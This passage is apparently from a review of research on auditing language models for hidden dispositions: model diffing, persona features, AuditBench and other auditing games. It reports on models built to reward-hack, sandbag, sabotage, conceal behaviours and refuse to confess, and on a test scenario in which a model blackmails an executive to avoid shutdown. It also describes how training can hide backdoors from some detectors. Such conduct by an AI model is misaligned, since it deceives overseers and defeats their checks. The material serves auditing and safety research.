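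The same paper tested a model organism that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from synthetic documents describing the cheats and then through reinforcement learning. This training made it misbehave more broadly. Safety training later improved its behavior in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, such as a function to check credit card numbers, and forced each reply to begin with "I". At that word, the lens showed terms such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were essentially absent in a model that hadn't been trained to cheat. Half the requests didn't mention a test that the model could have cheated on. However, the lens showed no signal on prompts unrelated to code, so an auditor who used it only on ordinary conversations would have missed the problem, just as behavioral tests did.

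The words were also present before reinforcement learning, when the model's only exposure to cheating was through documents about it. They may partly reflect the subject of those documents, which would make them weaker evidence of an intention to deceive than they seem.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If a disposition comes from recent training, a developer usually still has the model as it was before. Researchers call the comparison of two versions model diffing. With *W* and *h* for the earlier version and *W*′ and *h*′ for the later one, they can compute two differences:

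$$\Delta W = W' - W, \qquad \delta(x) = h'(x) - h(x)$$

The weight difference Δ*W* is the same for every input, but the activation difference δ(*x*) depends on the input *x*, so it can miss a disposition that *x* doesn't activate.

Even so, activation differences on unrelated text can be very informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms, each made by further training on a narrow subject. They ran each model from before and after this training on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and used them to steer the models. One organism had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words from its averages included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the team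 steered it while asking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included an offer of a cozy cat coffee.

The team gave these results to GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to both versions, and asked it what the training had been about. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. With fifty prompts but no activation results, it identified 39%. This was a fairly low bar, since "cake baking" was an acceptable answer for a model trained on false facts about cakes. When GPT-5 also had to give specific details, it succeeded for 30% of the organisms with the activation results and 1% without them.

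Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cakes all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To test this, they took the direction *u* of the average difference, scaled to length one, and restored the earlier model's activation along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h' - (u \cdot h' - u \cdot h)\,u$$

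This change made the later version worse at predicting its training data in all three models tested. In two of them, it also improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the model had been favoring its training subject where it shouldn't. In the third, it made those predictions slightly worse, but so did similar changes along unrelated directions.

This explanation also suggests why more varied training should leave fainter traces. Suppose training shifts the activation by *v* on a share *q* of ordinary text and doesn't change it on the rest. The average difference is then *qv*. *q* is close to 1 for a model that leans towards cakes everywhere, and close to 0 for a model whose disposition needs a rare condition. Training on many subjects also produces shifts in many directions, which partly cancel in the average.

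The team's other results fit this account. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 could no longer consistently identify the objective. Mixing in a tenth as much also weakened the traces considerably, although one model then learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The 91% result therefore applies to narrow training, and we can infer little from it about dispositions that form during the long and varied training of a commercial model.

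An auditor may not need activations to find these traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the two versions' output probabilities on ordinary text, and it also works on the cat-loving model and the cake model. The advantage over questioning the model may come more from having the earlier version and exact probabilities than from examining its activations.

A backdoor is harder to find because ordinary text may not activate it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weights, activations and output probabilities on the same set of backdoors. The models were all built from Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from a rare string of characters to the topic of the prompt. The hidden behaviors included repeating a fixed reply, complying with harmful requests and taking a negative view of one person.

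To read the weight difference, the researchers split it into pairs of directions:

$$\Delta W\,h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(r_i \cdot h)\,u_i$$

Each *r* is an input direction, the matching *u* is the direction added to the output when the input has a component along *r*, and σ measures the strength of the pair. On ordinary text, *r* · *h* may be so small that the activations hardly change. But *u* is still in the weight difference, and a refined version of the Jacobian lens can turn it into a ranked list of words. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of that list.

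On the plain backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The researchers then trained variants that stayed close to the original model whenever the trigger was absent. For these, comparing outputs or activations ranked the words that revealed the backdoor much lower. The weight comparison was mostly unaffected, and its best version ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other changes to the training hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, so no method worked against every attempt at evasion.

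Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick, not a detector, because it requires knowing the right word in advance. They also assume that the earlier version does not have the disposition. If it does, subtracting one version from the other removes the evidence.

Not every difference means something is wrong. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control model, because that model had also learned to recognize it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar problem with methods that look for features found in only one version of a model. Training can rotate the direction that represents a familiar concept, and the method may then report the concept as new.

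*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a method of this kind that seems to have fewer false alarms. It found features that affected behavior in all ten of the narrowly trained models in its tests, and it reported no meaningful difference between two identical copies of a Llama model. But identical copies have no rotated directions, so that comparison doesn't test whether the method mistakes a familiar concept for a new one when its direction has rotated.

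### Language models that interpret weights

Some researchers hope to have a language model explain the weights in ordinary English. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior. They made 4,760 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these to train one more adapter to make the altered model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", and kept the other 100 for testing.

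The researchers tested the model without giving it its secret code. On a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic, answers from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 4.76 with the extra adapter and 1.21 without it. The method worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in its training. Inspection can therefore recover a disposition that the question itself does not activate, at least when researchers have thousands of similar examples to train on.

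Those examples mattered a great deal. When Goel and colleagues used the topic-finding adapter on models that had learned a news story, its score fell to 1.25, barely better than asking directly. They also trained an adapter to name the secret code, and it failed on all 100 test cases for each of the five models. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the method reads weights at all. The altered model is running when it answers, so the adapter may read activations instead.

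Other systems take the weights as input. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's attributes and performance without running the model it belongs to. *LoRAcles* presents language models that answer questions about an adapter's weights, and claims the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviors. *Weight Oracles* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of having a language model predict a network's output from all of its raw weights. The networks were tiny, with vectors of 8 or 16 numbers, compared with several thousand in a commercial model. Even with networks this small and access to every weight, the language model's main difficulty was combining the steps of the computation.

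Without special training, a language model seems to be poor at interpreting another network's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a general-purpose model could do local arithmetic on weights but showed no evidence of tracing a computation through the network. When it named the categories a network had learned to recognise, it seemed to rely largely on prior knowledge of public datasets.

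The more successful systems all examine a small change to a known model. A disposition formed during the original training has no adapter to inspect. Goel and colleagues raise the question of whether a larger version of their method could get a model to describe itself without an adapter, but they leave it open.

### Signals that appear before the behavior

Inspecting a model's internals might also reveal a disposition that is still too weak to affect its answers. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

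The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, and picked the thousand features of most interest from those whose activity had risen. They steered the model with each one to see which could produce misaligned answers, and narrowed the list to ten. The most effective feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the toxic persona feature. Its activity separated every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one.

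The researchers trained models on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for subtly incorrect health advice, and 75% for insecure code. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Wang and colleagues suggest that such features could provide an early warning. However, their experiment compared separate models trained on different data mixtures and did not follow a single model over time. It shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioral score does, but it does not show whether the feature would rise first during one training run.

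A score of zero also doesn't show whether the models trained on 5% bad data had a disposition to misbehave or just a representation that had moved in that direction. They might have misbehaved under some condition that the 44 prompts didn't include, as the fish-recipe model did when someone mentioned a fishing trip. A different model in the study gives firmer evidence that a change in representation can warn of misbehavior. It had learned to cheat on real coding problems, and it also scored zero on the main misalignment test while the toxic persona feature was more active than before. Further tests did find more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight.

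The researchers knew what kind of behavior they wanted to explain, which an auditor wouldn't. To check how much this mattered, they ranked features using only the training data, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the top hundred. A person could read through a hundred features, but deciding which of them affected behavior still required a test for the known behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their case as relatively straightforward.

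### Bringing out a hidden behavior

An auditor can try removing whatever they suspect is holding a disposition back. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how researchers at Anthropic did this with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a known test scenario in which the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 read the messages, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

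The researchers ablated the lens directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and other words that indicated the situation was artificial. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. The model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs without the ablation and 3% with it. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs without the ablation and in 13 of the 180 with it, or about 7%. By the rule of three, finding no attempts in 180 runs puts the normal rate below about 1.7%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers note that earlier work also found that evaluation awareness inhibits misaligned actions.

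The model still refused in most of the altered runs. It often reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever its own situation, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behavior.

The ablation may have created a disposition rather than revealed one, since interventions on activations can create misbehavior. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona, it gave misaligned answers even though it had none of the bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered aligned open models with single features and produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant representations exist before any misaligned training. A model trained on a lot of fiction needs some representation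 of villains. If being able to make a model act like a villain counted as a hidden disposition, every capable model would have that disposition, and finding it would not help an auditor.

In the earlier notation, a model has a disposition to misbehave if *f*(*x*) is high for some input *x* that it could actually receive, with its weights and computation unaltered. An intervention instead measures how often the altered model misbehaves. The result is evidence about *f* only if some real input would put the unaltered model into a similar state.

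By this standard, the blackmail result is more persuasive than the steering results. Removing signs of a test doesn't push the model towards blackmail, and a model working in a real company would presumably see fewer such signs. The ablated state is therefore at least an attempt to imitate a condition found in deployment. Nothing in ordinary use resembles a strong, constant push towards a toxic persona.

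The paper concludes that the ablation brought out a propensity that was otherwise entirely concealed. That may be right, but other explanations are possible. The ablated words included "hypoth", "fals" and "experiment", which a model might need to think about consequences or doubt what it reads. Without them it could have reasoned worse in general, and a model that reasons worse may blackmail someone for reasons unrelated to tests. Ablating an equal number of unrelated directions would help to rule this out. The best confirmation would be a scenario realistic enough that the unaltered model takes it for real and then attempts blackmail. Without such a case, the 13 in 180 result is a good reason to keep looking but can't be used to estimate how the model behaves in real use.

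Wang and colleagues could also run a check on models that already misbehaved. Steering these models away from the toxic persona direction reduced their misalignment, which shows that the misbehavior depended on that direction. An auditor looking for a disposition that hasn't yet shown in behavior can't run this check, because there is no misbehavior to reduce.

### Limits in principle

Some dispositions may be impossible to find by any practical method. Goel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a short program that returns "yes" if the SHA-256 hash of its input equals a certain value, and "no" otherwise. A hash is a number computed from the input, and as far as anyone knows, it is infeasible to work backward from a SHA-256 hash to an input that produces it. Someone reading the program can therefore see that it can return "yes" but can't work out which input makes it do so. Goel and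 colleagues suspect that something similar explains why their method could find hidden topics but not secret codes, though they describe this as partly speculation.

The program still makes it obvious that there is a secret input. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work that goes further, concluding that a backdoor can in principle be undetectable. They infer that no detector can catch every backdoor, and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. But the theoretical work concerns backdoors that someone builds deliberately. Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything from an auditor, and the possibility of building an undetectable backdoor is no evidence that training produces one by accident.

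The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has considered a version of the problem in which no one has sabotaged the model. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what a set of cameras will show. It might predict smiling people because an action would make people happy, or because the action would tamper with the cameras. These two mechanisms produce the same output, but ARC hopes that the difference can always be detected from the model's internal computation.

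Its hardest test case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and seeing whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod{n}$$

A number *n* passes the Fermat test for *a* if *aⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*. For example, with *n* = 5 and *a* = 2, 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. Most other numbers fail for some *a*. With *n* = 6 and *a* = 2, 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 2. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. Someone using only the Fermat test could not tell a Carmichael number from a prime.

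Mathematicians have better tests that tell the two apart, so this isn't a true counterexample, and ARC didn't know of one. But the better tests don't follow from the Fermat test in any obvious way, and the post's author worried that training might likewise produce a system that uses two mechanisms without producing a way to tell them apart. The author gave perhaps a 20% chance that a general theorem exists and is strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

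If there is no efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart, interpretability can't provide one, however well researchers understand the model in other respects. In some sense, the model wouldn't have information about which mechanism was at work either, so it wouldn't be hiding anything. ARC is looking for solutions that hold in the worst case, where a single exotic counterexample matters, and the post gives no reason to think that present-day models contain one. According to the post, even if such cases exist, they may remain manageable for a long time, possibly even when AI systems are well beyond human ability.

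## How often do auditors find planted objectives?

Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditing works on today's models. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people or AI agents try to find it without knowing what it is. The first team can then check their answers.

### The reward-model game

Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025, using the model that puts chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was made. Anthropic first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a harmless taste for chocolate and a preference against advising people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to work out that all the odd habits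 came from a single motive, pleasing reward models.

Three of the four teams of people who tried found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing methods. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, since this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

Auditors can find a planted objective with little understanding of the model by using interpretability tools to search its training data. In its post on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic explains that the tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to that data. If an SAE's training text includes the documents about the invented study, the SAE probably has features for them. An auditor who sees one of these features active can look up the passages that activate it most strongly, and those passages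 describe the objective in plain English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues base this criticism on Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 project that had AI agents play the same game. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but they failed when the SAE's training text left out the documents about the study. This is a serious problem for finding an objective that nobody planted, because the data responsible for that objective might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

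A public replication suggests that an SAE can pick up planted habits without having been trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questions about its motive. Black-box methods then revealed almost nothing. Asking the original model to continue a third-person description of the assistant had exposed the reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples, but the rate in the replication was close to zero. The researchers then applied a standard SAE trained on ordinary chat. One of its twenty most active features was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which were planted habits.

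That feature connects seemingly unrelated habits, which is what an auditor needs. However, in the original Llama model it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, along with some text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label based on such text could easily have ignored the feature. The researchers ran no auditing game with the new model, so they don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the motive.

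### Finding the motive without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the original task without giving the auditor any training data. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the paper on the original game. It could talk to the target and use interpretability tools, including an SAE and an NLA trained only on generic text. The agent won if its final report established that the target knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

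According to Anthropic's post, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is at least fourfold, but the agents still failed in most runs. A developer could simply repeat the audit. If runs succeed independently 12% of the time, the chance of at least one success in twenty is

$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 0.92$$

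The developer would then have twenty reports and would need some way to tell which of them was right.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for something like a recipe and got one with chocolate. It then applied the NLA across the reply and found text describing the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases. This text appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. They mainly helped the agents connect a habit they had already seen with the reason for it.

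The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the target, so its weights had already been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. This seems fair, since a developer auditing its own model could do the same. The scoring is more open to question. The researchers thought the earlier project's grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to its instructions and adjusted the instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. The change makes sense for a test of whether auditors can win without documents, but it also favors the kind of evidence NLAs supply.

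When agents could search the training data, their success depended heavily on where they looked. Agents with access only to the early training data, which contained the invented study, often found the study almost at once by searching for "reward model". NLAs didn't help these agents and were almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched mainly there, but NLAs did improve their results.

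### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 targets, so it can show how much success depends on the type of flaw and the way it was planted, which a game with a single target can't. The targets are all made from Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flatter every user, and others become peppier as a conversation goes on. Several misbehave only in particular situations. For example, some favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others hide messages about AI welfare in text that appears to be meant as synthetic data.

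The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when questioned, models trained on documents confessed to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.

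An auditor could catch such a model just by asking, so the researchers also trained the models not to confess, again using two methods. In imitation training, the model learned from transcripts of its confessions that another model had rewritten to remove the admission. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. After KTO, confession rates fell to about 2% for the document-trained models and 1% for the others. With 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession, there are 56 models.

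The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set.

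This scoring is generous, since an agent can report nine behaviors the target doesn't have and still succeed. Every target also has a planted behavior, so AuditBench can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The success rates are much more useful for comparing tools than for deciding how far to trust a particular finding.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best on behaviors that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. The most useful additions were three black-box techniques that take the model out of its usual role:

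- Text completion gives the model a piece of raw text to continue, without the formatting of a chat.
- User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- Prefilling supplies the opening words of its reply and lets it carry on.

In the most successful versions of these tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all of the target's answers. The agent's success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user sampling and 51.6% with prefilling. Without the helper, the agent wrote the inputs itself, and its success rate with the same techniques was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat. AuditBench did not test a helper that asked a hundred ordinary chat questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the unusual techniques and how much from asking more varied questions.

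White-box tools helped only with some kinds of target. The table shows how the average success rate with the five white-box tools compared with chat alone:

| How the behavior was planted | Imitation training against confession | KTO training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Within 1 point | 3.8 points lower |

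Results for the easiest group varied widely around the average. One white-box tool, which steered the target towards honesty, scored 11 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and another kind of steering did best among them, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

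The white-box tools did best on models trained on tens of thousands of documents about their own behavior. Minder's team found that such narrow training can leave traces of its subject in the activations, even on unrelated text. A developer cannot know which of the four groups its own model most resembles, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target. They warn that a benchmark with only one kind could create false confidence.

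### Two behaviors that depend on the situation

Anti-AI Regulation, one of the 14 behaviors, shows how a white-box tool can lead an agent to something it would probably miss otherwise. Models with this behavior express skepticism about proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE analyzed activations from 50 generic prompts and found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

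This is fairly close to what an interpretability audit is supposed to do. Generic prompts gave the agent a clue about a behavior it hardly ever saw by chatting, so it knew what to ask about. But other tools did better than the SAE. The agent succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles, and in 15 runs each using prefilling and text completion with a helper. The researchers had also developed and tuned their tools on this model and eleven others, so the result doesn't show that the SAE tool would do as well on a model it wasn't tuned on.

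None of the white-box tools helped with Contextual Optimism. Models with this behavior give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools drew activations from a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. Presumably nothing in those prompts suggested that the user worked at Anthropic, so the behavior may never have become active.

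User sampling with a helper found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both after imitation training. When the target had to write a user's message, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated researchers from different AI companies. This black-box method found a trigger that the auditor hadn't thought of and that the model never mentioned when writing as the assistant. Its success on the conversation-trained model is surprising, because that model's training had adjusted the weights only to predict the assistant's messages.

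User sampling may work less well if a disposition arises in some other way. Here the condition was a type of user who appeared repeatedly in the training data, so the model was likely to reproduce that type. It would be less likely to generate, say, a combination of tools and permissions that was absent from its training data.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave all of a tool's output to a language model and asked it to guess the behavior, or had a grader who knew the answer judge whether individual pieces of output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in these tests did little to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

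The agent rarely used its tools well, which was part of the problem. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion on its own, it never did. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why a helper that automatically produced a hundred varied inputs improved the results so much.

Tools could also lead the agent away from a strategy that worked. Petri, an automated system from Anthropic, holds long conversations with a model to look for misconduct. In one condition, the agent received Petri's 50 most alarming transcripts. The agent found the Animal Welfare behavior, in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in only 37 with Petri's results. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs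 they used their questions to test ideas such as self-preservation, which Petri's standard scenarios tend to raise. Petri helped with another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. Overall, though, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

Honesty steering reduced the overall success rate more, to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time following up these confessions. An auditor who changed a model's activations to make it tell the truth about itself would have no simple way to separate true confessions from false ones without an answer key.

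The agent didn't always reach the right conclusion, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Confirming a suggested explanation is much easier than thinking of it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

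### Secrets that a model refuses to tell

The AuditBench agent had little idea what behavior it was looking for. An auditor has a simpler task when it knows what kind of secret a model is keeping and has to recover it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One kind gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction. The third learned the user's gender indirectly from its training examples and tailors its advice accordingly. The auditor was a smaller language model.

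When the target was answering ordinary questions, and so had to use its secret, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. When someone instead asked for the secret outright, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and with gender, although random guessing would be right half the time for gender. A simple prefill starts the reply with "My secret is:" and lets the model finish the sentence. White-box tools generally helped too, but by less. No method worked well for the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word.

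Cywiński and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the weaker white-box results. A model doesn't need to use its secret to refuse to reveal it, so the secret was present in the activations for only some of the replies. A direct question can therefore be a poor input for a white-box tool. An auditor may learn more by giving the model a task that requires the hidden information and reading its activations while it works.

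In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secret, and the traces of this narrow training made white-box tools do unrealistically well on the secret word. They corrected this in the published version by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Narrow training could inflate the results of any auditing game whose designers don't guard against it.

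### Telling flawed models from innocent ones

A useful audit must also clear innocent models, because a developer could avoid releasing a dangerous model simply by rejecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included innocent models, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. It matters because developers and governments use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

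A red team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak were sandbaggers, and the red team could show this because each had a password that restored its full ability. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the mistakes of a much smaller Llama model. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, and Oak only on a set of computer security challenges. Oak's password was a small change in the prompt's indentation. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

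The auditors had 160 hours of working time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. They suspected all three models that had no planted objective, each with at least 90% confidence, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The auditors would have reached somewhat better answers if they had relied on the probes. The probes indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many of the tests, but they also raised false alarms about double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them. The red team had seen similar probes make this mistake and chose the habit partly for that reason. The rules did not allow it to train the models against white-box detectors, so it guessed what would produce false alarms, and the guess was correct.

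The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. If a model's score jumps after it is trained on one correct answer, it probably already had the ability. The auditors used this method to catch Cedar and clear one innocent model, but they also withdrew their correct verdict on Oak and ended with two right out of five. They had run out of time to try the training on Oak's security challenges, where later analysis suggests it would have worked. Training on one correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved some innocent models' scores, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

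Anthropic had much more success with models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally helps audit Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to review the results. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both benign models.

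The researcher identified all five correctly without using interpretability. Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only the most flagrant saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but that evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misconduct of other kinds. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a saboteur wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier Anthropic agent, which also searched for misconduct by holding hundreds of conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

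Treutlein and colleagues present their result as evidence only about overt saboteurs. They did not train the models to conceal anything or to behave well when an input looked like a test. Auditing can become much harder when a red team works against the auditors, as in the sandbagging game, although that game's models may also be harder to catch than any that would arise by accident.

### Hidden motives and behavior that never appears

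Nearly all these models showed their flaw to anyone who gave them the right task. AuditBench confirmed that every target displayed its planted behavior more than the original Llama did in situations written to bring it out. In the reward-model game, an auditor could also ask for a recipe and see the model add chocolate, which left only the motive to find. Cedar's poor scores were visible from the start, and the auditors had to decide whether the scores reflected its real ability.

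Finding a disposition that hasn't yet appeared in behavior is a different problem. Let *e* be the chance that the behavior comes out during an audit. Let *a* be the chance that the auditor identifies the flaw after seeing the behavior, and *b* the chance of identifying it without seeing the behavior. The overall success rate is then

$$P(\text{success}) = e\,a + (1-e)\,b$$

Suppose the behavior appears in 90% of audits (*e* = 0.9), and the auditor identifies the disposition 40% of the time when the behavior appears (*a* = 0.4) and 2% of the time when it doesn't (*b* = 0.02). The auditor then succeeds 36.2% of the time, about the same as the AuditBench agent with chat alone, and almost all of those successes come from audits where the behavior appeared. If a disposition stays unexpressed throughout the audit, *e* is zero and the same auditor succeeds 2% of the time. The published success rates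 combine these quantities, so readers can learn very little about *b* from a good score.

White-box tools seem to succeed mostly by raising *e* or *a*. In the Anti-AI Regulation case, the SAE suggested a topic, and questions about it brought out the behavior. In the NLA runs, the agent usually brought out a habit first and then found the reason for it. Both are useful to a developer, because a flaw that an auditor can trigger on purpose is much easier to confirm, and knowing the motive behind one odd habit may help predict others.

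Some evidence suggests that *b* is above zero, at least for the reward-model organism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on nine prompts. Some called for one of the planted habits, and others were general, such as "What is your hidden goal?" Terms related to the objective appeared even for the general prompts, and the text sometimes named the Oxford study. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and the planted motive affected a great many of the model's replies, so it may have been much easier to find than a disposition with a rare trigger.

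An auditing game could measure *b* directly. The red team would plant a behavior with a trigger that the auditors couldn't produce, and use the trigger to confirm the behavior was there. The game would also include control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, which recognized the trigger but responded to it normally. AuditBench's Contextual Optimism behavior comes fairly close to this design because chatting rarely brought it out, and the white-box tools didn't help with it.

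## What has inspection found in production models?

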